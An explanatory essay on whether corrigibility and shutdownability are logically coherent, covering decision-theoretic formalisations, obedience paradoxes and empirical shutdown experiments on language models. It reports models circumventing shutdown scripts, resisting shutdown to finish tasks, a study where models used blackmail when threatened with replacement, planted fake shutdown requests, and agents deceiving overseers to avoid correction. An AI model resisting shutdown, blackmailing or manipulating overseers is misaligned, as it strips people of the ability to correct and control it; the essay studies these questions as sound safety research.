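# Are corrigibility and shutdownability logically coherent?

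## What corrigibility and shutdownability require, and what would make them incoherent

A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it, and does not manipulate those people. Correction includes switching the system off and changing its goals. Shutdownability is narrower. A shutdownable system shuts down when its overseer (whoever has the right to correct it) wants it to, and does not try to prevent or cause the shutdown command.

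AI safety researchers study corrigibility and shutdownability mostly with tools from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. An agent can usually do more for its current goal if it stays on and nobody changes that goal. An agent capable enough to act on this has a reason to resist correction, whatever its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues brought the first concept into the field in *Corrigibility* (2015) and asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent without that reason. Several later results appear to show that no capable, useful agent can be corrigible or shutdownable, but other researchers have proposed formal agents that seem to be. Whether these findings conflict depends on what the two properties require and on what "incoherent" means.

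### The lists of requirements

Soares and colleagues give two lists, the first in ordinary language. A corrigible agent:

1. at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when these break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage;
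4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They then make the problem tractable by reducing it to a shutdown button, which stands for any command to shut down. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which they did and acts again. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. If each discovered fact is worth one point, an even chance of ten facts or none has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed four facts.

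The programmers start with a function $U_N$ for normal operation, a first and possibly flawed attempt at stating their own goals, and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function $U$ that meets at least these five requirements:

1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent them from pressing the button.
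3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the pressing in some other way.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The formal list differs from the ordinary-language list in more than notation. It omits the repair of broken safety measures and covers deception only where it affects the button. It adds a ban on causing a shutdown and a requirement that the agent be useful, whereas the ordinary-language list doesn't require the agent to accomplish anything. The formal list also concerns the incentives that a utility function creates, while the informal one concerns what the agent attempts. *Human Control* (2023) explains this last difference. Corrigibility is partly about intentions, so formalising it directly would probably require a formal theory of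 intent, and incentives serve as a substitute. *Human Control* defines a related property, shutdown instructability, by the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Such a definition is easier to test because nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises utility, but it holds only relative to a particular human and a particular interaction.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a shorter list of requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. The list does not mention a utility function, so his results cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 theorems do. He notes that it omits repairing the button, accepting changes to the agent's architecture, and maintaining all this behavior when the agent modifies itself or creates subagents. The list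 therefore describes a useful shutdownable agent, which may fall well short of a corrigible one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, revises the list again. He replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind, requires compliance only in specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. An agent that deliberately gets itself switched off by warning its overseers of a disaster it is about to cause would satisfy Thorstad's list but not Thornley's, at least on a literal reading. A proof that relies on the ban on causing shutdown therefore does not apply to Thorstad's version, so even small differences between lists can determine whether an impossibility result holds.

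### Preferences and the VNM axioms

Most of the formal results concern the pattern of an agent's preferences, and stating them requires two more terms. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation, such as "look for facts until someone presses the button, then shut down". A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. For instance, the agent finds six facts at the first step, finds two at the second, and shuts down at the third. Saying that an agent "knows" or "wants" something is shorthand here. As Thornley notes, the agent need only act as if it did.

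A gamble assigns probabilities to outcomes. Demski, in an exposition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, lists the four conditions on preferences between gambles that go by the name of the VNM axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent with no ranking at all between a short run that yields five facts and a long run that yields five facts breaks this axiom.
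- Transitivity: preferences chain together. An agent that prefers six facts to five, and five to four, prefers six to four.
- Continuity: if one option ranks between two others, some gamble on the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. For an agent that simply counts facts, an even chance of ten or none is as good as a certain five.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change their ranking. An agent that prefers six facts to five also prefers a coin toss between six and none to a coin toss between five and none.

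Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent acts to maximise the expected value of some utility function. The agent need not compute or represent that function. Preferences that break at least one axiom are VNM-incoherent.

Completeness will matter most in what follows, because an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, a slight improvement to either option will make it prefer that one. If it has a preferential gap, it may still have no preference after the improvement. For example, it may still not rank the short run against the long run with five facts, even if the short run gains a sixth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, because on their view rationality constrains the judgements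 an agent has but does not oblige it to have one about everything. Most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill in its gaps without violating the other conditions, especially transitivity.

### Three charges under one word

Calling corrigibility or shutdownability incoherent may mean, first, that the requirements are logically inconsistent. If so, no possible agent could meet them all, just as no whole number is both even and odd, and no architecture or training method could produce one that did.

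A second charge is that an agent needs VNM-incoherent preferences to meet the requirements. *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* makes this charge about agents that accept correction towards many different policies. It exempts only the trivial case in which the agent's reward is the same in every state and the agent merely has no objection to being corrected. When a reader suggested using "never" in the title, the reply was that the result covered one particular decision process and that a general proof might or might not exist.

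How much VNM-incoherence matters depends on whether advanced agents have to satisfy the VNM axioms. *there are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the VNM theorem, which can be proved without substantive assumptions, from the prediction that sufficiently advanced agents will obey the axioms. Discussions of AI safety tend to conflate the two. People usually support the prediction with money-pump arguments, in which an agent that violates the axioms accepts a series of trades one by one and ends up worse off. These arguments do need substantive assumptions, one of which is likely false according to the essay. A VNM-incoherent agent may be exploitable or merely unusual, but it is possible, since human subjects break the axioms in laboratory experiments.

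The remaining objection is that corrigible or shutdownable agents are possible but would be of little use. A stone, for example, never resists shutdown but does no useful work. Thornley's concern is largely of this kind. He argues that powerful agents are hard to make both shutdownable and useful, and that if shutdownable agents can't be made useful, developers may choose to build useful agents that aren't shutdownable. Others dispute that the two goals conflict. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent, and presents a design meant to secure both if the humans are mildly vigilant. *Corrigibility Transformation* finds no earlier specification of goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and claims to provide a method that makes nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing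 performance. Logical independence is a modest result because it doesn't establish how much performance an agent loses by having both properties. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and argues that it is large for some existing designs.

The objection that such agents would be useless can turn into the objection that their requirements are inconsistent, because both the five formal requirements and Thornley's list include usefulness. If "competently" means doing some worthwhile task well, a modest agent qualifies. If it means doing everything exactly as well as an agent with no shutdown button would, this requirement may conflict with the others, and a practical drawback then looks like a logical contradiction.

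### What a theorem proves and what an example proves

An impossibility theorem derives a contradiction from the requirements and some background premises. For example, suppose an agent maximises expected utility and assigns 10 to continued operation and 0 to shutdown. The chance of shutdown is 50%, but the agent can reduce it to 10% by interfering with the shutdown button, without losing any utility. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5 and interfering has 9, so the agent interferes. If we also require that the agent not interfere, no agent can meet all the conditions.

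The proof is sound, but it shows only that at least one of its assumptions must be given up, which need not be the requirement itself. The designers could instead assign 10 to both outcomes, penalise interfering, or build an agent that does not maximise expected utility or cannot change the odds. Thornley's three theorems have the same structure but much weaker premises. He likewise concludes that designers can be sure an agent won't manipulate the button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. In a first look at those conditions, he found none for which it was clear both that a useful agent could learn to violate it and that doing so would make the agent more shutdownable. This finding concerns the prospects for engineering such an agent and does not show that one is logically impossible.

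Proving consistency takes much less, because a single agent that meets every requirement shows that the requirements don't contradict each other, even if the agent is impractical.

Thornley describes such an agent, though for another purpose. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, shuts down when its operators want it to. It does not know that they could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so any goals it has don't affect whether it shuts down. It does not try to prevent or cause the shutdown, and it plays its games very well. MuZero therefore satisfies all three of Thornley's conditions as he words them, which shows that those conditions are consistent. It meets neither of the 2015 lists, however. It does not repair or report broken safety measures, so it is not corrigible in the ordinary-language sense. The formal list requires the agent's utility function to give it an incentive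 to shut down, but MuZero's gives it none, and it shuts down only because its operators stop the program.

The theorems also assume that the agent can interfere with its own shutdown. Nobody in the debate worries about MuZero, which Thornley contrasts with "Robot", an imaginary agent that has a goal, knows that humans could shut it down, and can disable its own off-switch. Soares and colleagues similarly observe that it is straightforward to program a simple agent to stop at the press of a button. Problems arise only when the agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

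Even this premise does not produce a contradiction by itself. In the situations Thornley analyses, the agent can always leave the button alone, so a policy of always doing so exists. Proving that an agent will not follow that policy requires assumptions about how the agent ranks its options and how that ranking guides its choices.

Some language models can already interfere with shutdown, at least in a test environment. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the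 behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown proceed. The experiment covered a single task with trivial stakes, so it supports no general conclusion about how trained models behave. Still, the same model interfered under one instruction and complied under another, so the ability to interfere did not by itself determine its behaviour.

### From a formalisation to the concept

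A theorem applies to a formalisation, which is a mathematical definition meant to make an informal concept precise. A contradiction in a formalisation counts against the concept itself only if every adequate formalisation needs the same premises. Otherwise, the contradiction comes from how that formalisation defines the concept. Likewise, a formal agent shows that the concept is coherent only if the definition it satisfies is adequate. An adequate formalisation classifies clear cases correctly, so it counts an agent that disables its off-switch as a failure and does not count a stone as a useful agent.

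Two requirements on the formal list of 2015 conflict under one reading. One tells the agent to keep its subagents shutdownable, and the last tells it to maximise $U_N$ "otherwise". Suppose an agent that runs a construction site is about to write the control software for the heavy machinery, and making the machines respond to a shutdown command would take an extra hour that $U_N$ does not reward. If "otherwise" means acting exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until someone presses the button, the agent skips this work and breaks the requirement about subagents. But "otherwise" could also mean maximising $U_N$ among the options that keep subagents shutdownable, which removes the contradiction. That still leaves the question of how much effort the agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour, because an agent told to preserve it however much effort that takes might use enormous resources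 checking and rechecking it. Soares and colleagues noticed the tension and took it as a reason to ask how the intuitive requirements should be formalised.

Failed formalisations can also be evidence that corrigibility is hard to achieve, without showing that it is impossible. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, infers this difficulty in real systems from the messy obstacles in toy models. The strength of this inductive argument depends on how independent the failures are. If most of the failed attempts assume an agent that maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function, the later failures may add little evidence to the first. Soares and colleagues did not expect their own framework to last, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether, though they could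 not yet say what would replace it.

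## Contradictions in the informal wording

Some contradictions follow from the short statements people use to explain corrigibility, such as "carry out every change the overseer orders". Deriving them is easy and requires no decision theory, so adopting a different one would not remove them. It is harder to tell whether someone who wants a corrigible agent has to accept those statements.

### The order to become uncorrectable

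Suppose a corrigible agent must meet two requirements:

- Obedience: carry out every change to yourself that the overseer orders.
- Preservation: always preserve the overseer's ability to correct you.

Suppose the overseer orders the agent to permanently destroy every means of altering it or switching it off. If the agent complies, it violates preservation, because the overseer can no longer correct it. If it refuses, it violates obedience. It cannot satisfy both requirements, because either some means of correction survives or none does.

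This derivation assumes that the overseer gives the order and that the agent could carry it out, and nothing about the agent's preferences. An agent whose overseer never gives the order can meet both requirements throughout its life. But a policy has to specify what the agent does in every situation, including when it receives the order and could carry it out, and no policy meets both requirements in all of them.

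The 2015 wording is more careful. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to tolerate attempts to alter it, and only prefer that it assist. An agent can tolerate the removal of its off-switch by not resisting while the programmers remove it. If they tell the agent to remove the switch itself, it can decline without obstructing them. Here the preference for assistance gives way because the agent "must" preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down. Soares and colleagues also refer to "many forms of outside correction" rather than all forms.

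It is unclear whether an agent that lets the programmers remove the button has "preserved" their ability to correct it. If preserving that ability means protecting it against everyone, including the programmers, the agent has to resist them and the contradiction returns. If it means only that the agent's own actions must not destroy the ability, there is no contradiction. Soares and colleagues seem to intend the weaker reading, because they explain the requirement as a limit on which new agents a corrigible agent may create. Their requirement to repair safety measures could cause a similar problem, since a removed button looks much like a broken one. But they ask only that the agent tend to repair safety measures or at least notify the programmers, and it can tell them the button is gone without putting it back.

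In the paper's abstract, a corrigible system "cooperates with" whatever its creators regard as a corrective intervention, which is a stronger verb than the detailed list uses. Creators who see the update channel as a security hole may well regard closing it as a correction, and cooperating would then conflict with preserving the channel. The abstract therefore comes close to requiring both, while the detailed list does not.

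Designers who want more than tolerance have to reconcile the two requirements. One option is to rank preservation above obedience. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further and derives obedience from preservation. In one of its examples, a principal (an overseer) tells an agent to draw pictures of cats. The agent cares only about preserving the principal's power to correct it, and the pictures themselves have no bearing on that power. It draws them anyway because the principal exercises this power partly through verbal commands, and ignoring even one of them would weaken it.

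If a principal orders an agent to become uncorrectable, refusing disobeys that order, but complying makes all later orders ineffective. Presumably the agent should refuse because complying would take more power from the principal, but it then has to compare amounts of power, and the instruction to "preserve the ability to correct" includes no method for doing so. If the agent ranks preserving correction above obedience, it would also refuse a laboratory that wanted to release it from all further control, however carefully the laboratory had considered the decision. If it ranks obedience first, a single order given by mistake or under threat could permanently end correction.

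Another repair limits which orders a corrigible agent must follow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Anthropic's model Claude that makes a similar distinction. When the people instructing Claude are no longer legitimate principals, Claude need not support their efforts to oversee and correct it. It should instead act as its legitimate principals, and in particular Anthropic's official decision-making processes, would want.

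This limit covers a thief who orders the agent to become uncorrectable, but not a legitimate overseer who gives the same order through official channels. To cover that case, the designers must add that no such order can be legitimate, which amounts to ranking preservation first. The limit also leaves the agent to judge who is legitimate. An agent that wrongly concludes that its overseers have lost their authority will resist correction while following its instructions exactly. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, designing agents that are corrigible to legitimate authority and still refuse misuse is an unsolved problem.

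Designers can also attach times to the requirements, so that at each moment the agent obeys the overseer's latest order. Suppose the overseer orders the agent at noon to ignore all commands after one o'clock, then tells it at two o'clock to stop. The agent stops, because the two o'clock order is the latest. This works as long as the agent can undo what it did at noon. If the noon order was to destroy the only update channel, obeying it makes later obedience impossible, and the agent again needs a ranking. Under this rule, overseers also can't bind themselves in advance, which they might want to do if they expected someone to coerce them later.

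All these repairs produce consistent requirements. The unqualified pair is contradictory, but the 2015 list, on its more natural reading, does not include that pair.

### Two overseers with opposite orders

An agent with several overseers can receive conflicting orders, even if none of the orders concerns its correctability. For example, one overseer may tell it to stop at once while another, with equal authority, tells it to carry on. The agent then cannot satisfy the rule "Obey every order of every overseer". This situation is realistic. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, the operator and the end user may all have a claim on its behaviour.

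If overseers disagree about shutdown, the agent can follow a simple convention and stop when any of them tells it to. This gives each overseer a veto over work that all the others want, and anyone who gains control of the most careless overseer gets the same veto. There is no equally natural convention for changing the agent's goal. If one overseer wants the agent to work only on vaccines and another only on batteries, neither choice is the safe default, though the agent could suspend work until they agree. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists several lines of research on such conflicts, including formal models of who outranks whom and systems that refer disagreements to a higher level. It adds that deciding whose interests take precedence is partly a normative question of governance.

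If several people share the role of overseer and give conflicting orders, the conflict is only weak evidence that corrigibility is incoherent. Someone has to decide how to combine their orders before the overseer wants any one thing. A human employee would have the same problem with a committee that had no voting rule.

### The order "Disobey!"

A single overseer can also produce a contradiction with a single order, as Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

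- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command, and stops at the gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

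The paradox concerns explicit control, in which the system interprets commands almost literally. Someone gives such a system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it must disobey, so it has not obeyed. If it disobeys, it has done what it was told to do. It does not simply obey in either case, so no system can obey every order. Yampolskiy models the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on the self-reference in Gödel's incompleteness proof.

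The circularity depends on the order referring to itself. Yampolskiy's longer version, "disobey my orders", can also refer to the speaker's other orders. An agent that hears it and then hears "stop the car" has received two incompatible orders, which is an ordinary conflict like one between the orders of two overseers.

Yampolskiy also contrasts his paradox with orders that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". An agent that follows the paradoxical order thereby disobeys it, whereas the triangle order is simply impossible to carry out. The two kinds of order do differ, but the triangle order is enough to show that no agent can carry out every order, and it involves no self-reference.

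In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses a self-referential version of the paradox, the order "Disobey this order", to argue that the structure of explicit control is flawed and that absolute containment is impossible in theory. Explicit control here means that human operators impose hard-coded commands, such as a rule that removes social media posts containing certain keywords. Haider's conclusions follow only if absolute containment includes obeying every imperative sentence that anyone can formulate. The keyword filter does not accept imperative sentences, so the paradox cannot arise for it.

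Both authors compare the paradoxical order to Gödel's unprovable statements, but the comparison suggests a milder conclusion than theirs. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and a checkable list of axioms leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Mathematicians kept using such systems even though they are incomplete. An agent that obeys many orders but cannot obey a few peculiar ones would be incomplete in the same harmless sense.

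*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), a journal article, uses the paradox as one step in a longer argument that nobody can fully control advanced AI. *Limits to the controllability of AGI* (Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen) summarised the argument online, where one reader objected that it relied on "grossly non-central semantics" and covered only two extremes of a large space. The complaint about extremes seems fair. Yampolskiy argues separately against explicit and delegated control, but dismisses the two kinds in between because he says they trade control against safety and guarantee neither. He also rejects precise obedience to human orders as a desirable form of control, partly because people can give conflicting or paradoxical orders, so the paradox refutes a kind of obedience that he does not recommend.

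Corrigibility does not require that kind of obedience either. The 2015 list concerns attempts to alter the agent or turn it off, so it does not cover the command "Disobey!" A shutdown button conveys only one command, so nobody can use it to express a paradox. The closest equivalent that changes the agent's goal would be "adopt the goal of resisting all changes, including this one". An agent could follow that order by adopting the new goal, but nobody could correct it afterward, so the order belongs with those that abolish correction.

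The paradox disappears if the agent only has to obey orders it can carry out. The agent then has to judge which orders those are, and it might classify an inconvenient order as impossible. Haider's separate argument from undecidability concerns what people can predict about a program, not whether the program can be obedient.

### Honest reports and the shutdown button

The ban on interfering with the button raises a harder problem when people word it as "do not affect whether anyone presses the button", because that wording conflicts with "report known faults honestly".

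Suppose an agent discovers a fault in itself and can either report it or stay silent. The overseers press the button with probability 0.9 after a report and 0.1 after silence. If "do not affect" means that the probability must be the same whatever the agent does, the agent cannot comply, because the overseers' reactions determine the gap. If it means that the agent must leave the probability where it would otherwise have been, someone has to specify what "otherwise" refers to. The agent must stay silent if the baseline is silence, since a report would raise the probability by 0.8, but it must report the fault if the baseline is an honest report, since silence would lower the probability by the same amount.

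Randomising does not produce a neutral choice. If an agent reports a fault with probability $q$, the probability of a press is $0.1 + 0.8q$. If the neutral level were set at 0.5, the agent would have to report half of its faults, which nobody would call honest or neutral. "Do not affect" has no definite meaning here until a baseline is specified, and if that baseline is silence, the instruction forbids the agent from reporting faults honestly.

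However, neither of the main lists of requirements uses the word "affect". The formal 2015 list concerns the agent's incentives, and Thornley's list bans trying to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues explicitly decline to infer manipulation from a change in probability. Their proofs involve an action that is otherwise worse for the agent but makes a press less likely, and they point out that some such actions are innocent. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, and this might help convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible.

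Thornley's model includes a baseline. As Thorstad describes it, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability $g$, or act to lower or raise that probability. This baseline works when leaving the button alone is a single identifiable action. In the illustration, the agent doesn't touch the button whether it reports or stays silent, so the designers would still have to decide which of these counts as leaving it alone.

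### Telling manipulation from informing

An agent that reports a real fault may make its overseers more likely to press the shutdown button by the same amount as one that frightens them with an invented fault. A workable ban on influencing that decision has to allow the report and forbid the invention. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by the agent's intent, by the causal path of its influence, and by a baseline for the overseers' decision.

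Defining manipulation by intent is closest to the 2015 wording, which says the agent must not "attempt" to manipulate. An agent that reports faults only when it wants to be switched off is trying to cause a button press. An agent that reports every fault it finds, whether or not a press is likely, is not, even if it uses the same words. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know each agent's reasons, which may not be possible. A definition based on intent also misses some important cases. If training happened to reward a reassuring tone, a system could talk its overseers out of pressing the button without intending to.

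*Human Control* describes a different design, called causal indifference, in which the agent disregards its causal influence on the overseers' instruction. The agent evaluates its actions as if an outside intervention had fixed that instruction, so it gives no weight to any advantage it could gain by changing it. It still has reason to prepare for every instruction it might receive, and so to avoid building subagents that would ignore a shutdown command. But the design gives it no incentive to inform the human properly, so honesty has to come from a separate requirement. In the illustration, if writing the report takes a minute that the agent could spend on its task, the agent stays silent, and its calculation leaves out the fall in the probability of a press from 0.9 to 0.1.

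One could refine the causal test to allow influence through true beliefs and block influence through false beliefs or fear. That would rule out the invented fault, but not a report that mentions only the faults the agent has already repaired, since everything in such a report is true.

*Human Control* takes a baseline from the overseer's own interests. It calls the human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has lower expected utility for them than shutdown, given what they know:

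$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] \implies H = 0.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $U$ is the human's utility, $U_{S=0}$ is their utility if the system shuts down, $\mathrm{pa}^H$ is the information the human has when deciding, and $H = 0$ is a request to shut down. One condition for shutdown instructability is that the agent ensures vigilance.

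Suppose that, in the illustration, the overseers assign a utility of −10 to a faulty agent that keeps running, +1 to a sound agent that keeps running, and 0 to shutdown. After a report, letting the agent run has an expected utility of −10, so vigilant overseers press the button every time. Overseers who press it only nine times in ten are not vigilant, and an agent that has to ensure vigilance must raise the probability of a press from 0.9 to 1. This definition therefore requires the agent to influence the overseers in a way that "do not affect" would forbid.

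This condition can be more lenient about silence. If the agent never reports anything and the overseers know that one agent in twenty is faulty, letting it run has an expected utility of 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.45, so overseers who do not press the button still count as vigilant. If one agent in five is faulty, the expected utility is −1.2, and the overseers must press the button to count as vigilant. An agent can therefore conceal a rare fault without violating the condition, but concealing a common fault violates it if the overseers never press the button.

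*Human Control* acknowledges that its definition does not rule out other kinds of manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate the human into being vigilant, as long as its other actions do enough good to offset the harm. Vigilance is therefore a reasonable standard for shutdown decisions but a poor definition of manipulation.

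Soares and colleagues argue against relying on a penalty for clear cases of deception when designers lack an exact definition of it. An agent that maximises a function $U$ may believe that its programmers meant to give it another function, $U^*$, and that they may try to correct the error. It then does better according to $U$ if they believe that $U$ and $U^*$ are the same. A penalty for deception leaves that advantage in place and only gives the agent a reason to look for unusual ways of shaping the programmers' beliefs that the definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues consider this search dangerous even if it is likely to fail, because the programmers will have built a system that looks for ways to harm them. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

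The argument depends on gaps in the definition. If the definition covered every form of deception and the penalty were large enough, the search would find nothing worth doing. The programmers would still have reason not to want the search, which is why Soares and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive itself. They object to one way of enforcing the ban on manipulation, which leaves open whether a better design could combine that ban with honest reporting.

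### Language models with two unranked instructions

Conflicts between plain instructions also arise in practice. A user may tell a language model to finish a task and to allow itself to be shut down, without saying which takes priority. The two instructions conflict only if a shutdown request arrives before the task is finished.

The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, in which requesting the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown, had this form. Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time after an instruction to comply. According to Thorstad, a clarification that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task left the rate at 67%, while a statement that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%. Ranking therefore had a large effect, but only in its most emphatic form. The clarification had already put shutdown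 above the task, so a missing ranking cannot fully explain Grok 4's resistance.

The DeepMind paper *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) used a similar environment to investigate why models resist shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect a series of maths problems and submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would stop it from finishing the task. The paper counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice. This is a stricter standard than that of Schlatter and colleagues, who counted a model as resisting only if it answered later problems.

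Each condition had 1,000 episodes. The model complied in 7% of them when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when it was warned that a shutdown notice might appear and told to comply. When the instructions stated that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else, it complied in 100%, and this did not change when it also learned that its operators would wipe it and install a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown under these clarified instructions, in 500 samples each.

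A control experiment isolates the conflict better than the rewording does. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the original instructions, with no ranking, and sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. The clarified instructions ranked shutdown first and also told the model to keep requesting problems, which was added because the model had sometimes stopped responding altogether as a way to comply. Both changes may therefore have contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%.

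Another reason for caution is that Gemini wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that this environment provides little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, and they do not claim that their instructions would work elsewhere. Some readers objected that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is following the reasoning safety researchers have long predicted, and that an explicit instruction may suppress this only in the case it mentions. Another reader cited an Anthropic study in which most models used blackmail even without an assigned goal, when the only clear conflict was the threat of replacement. The lack of ranking between instructions evidently explains much of the behaviour in the maths experiments, but it cannot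 explain the blackmail.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. The tests used 150 recordings of agents doing software and command-line tasks, taken from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations with developers. The researchers cut each recording off at ten different points, inserted one of six kinds of shutdown request and observed the model's response, which gave 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for the request's digital signature to be checked to confirm that it came from the trusted operator.

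Non-compliance was uncommon. Terminal-Bench 2 had the highest overall rate, at 3.6%, compared with 1.4% for SWE-chat and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. The competing task accounts for part of the non-compliance. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses gave the task's priority as the reason, although a stated reason may not be the actual cause. Requests saying the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three datasets. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a bare order to stop. This is expected if the conflict matters, because cancelling the task withdraws the competing instruction. However, a request in the name of a human overseer did almost as well on SWE-chat, at 0.4%.

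On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Confirming that an order comes from the right person does not establish how it ranks against the order to finish the task, which that person may also have given.

Authority still mattered a good deal. Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without a way to verify authority. Separately, they planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, and stopping was the wrong response to these requests.

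| Model | Ignored genuine requests, with check | Ignored genuine requests, no check | Stopped for planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

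The planted fake requests were few and all used the same wording, so the last column is only a rough guide. Even so, the results show that limiting which orders count can lead a model to ignore genuine ones. Without a check on who was asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests and most of the fake ones, while Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost every fake request and nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, Fable 5 ignored no genuine request on these tasks, so its failures to stop probably came more from doubt about who was asking than from unwillingness to shut down.

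## Why a single utility function tends to seek or resist shutdown

Researchers have to infer from a language model's behaviour how it ranks a task against a shutdown request. Soares and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying an imaginary agent with explicit priorities. Their 2015 model combines a task utility $U_N$ and a shutdown utility $U_S$ into one function $U$, and $U$ and the agent's beliefs determine everything it does.

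If an agent can rewrite its own code, designers cannot reliably leave its goal unchanged and add a separate routine that stops the program after the shutdown button is pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why. An agent that wants paperclips, and understands that the routine would result in fewer of them, has a reason to delete the routine. It has a reason to keep the routine only if its utility function favours shutting down after a press.

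### The three-step model

Call the agent's first action $a_1$ and its observation of the button $o$. For its second action, $a_2$, it chooses whichever has the highest $U(a_1, o, a_2)$. Call that choice $A_2(a_1, o)$. At the first step the agent can predict it, so it picks the $a_1$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = \sum_{o} p(o; a_1)\, U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o)),$$

where $p(o; a_1)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after $a_1$. Since this probability depends on the first action, the model can represent an agent that blocks access to the button or talks the programmers out of using it.

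In the simplest version, the agent observes only whether someone pressed the button. After a press, $U_S$ equals $c$ if the agent shuts down and is lower if it does anything else. The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does.

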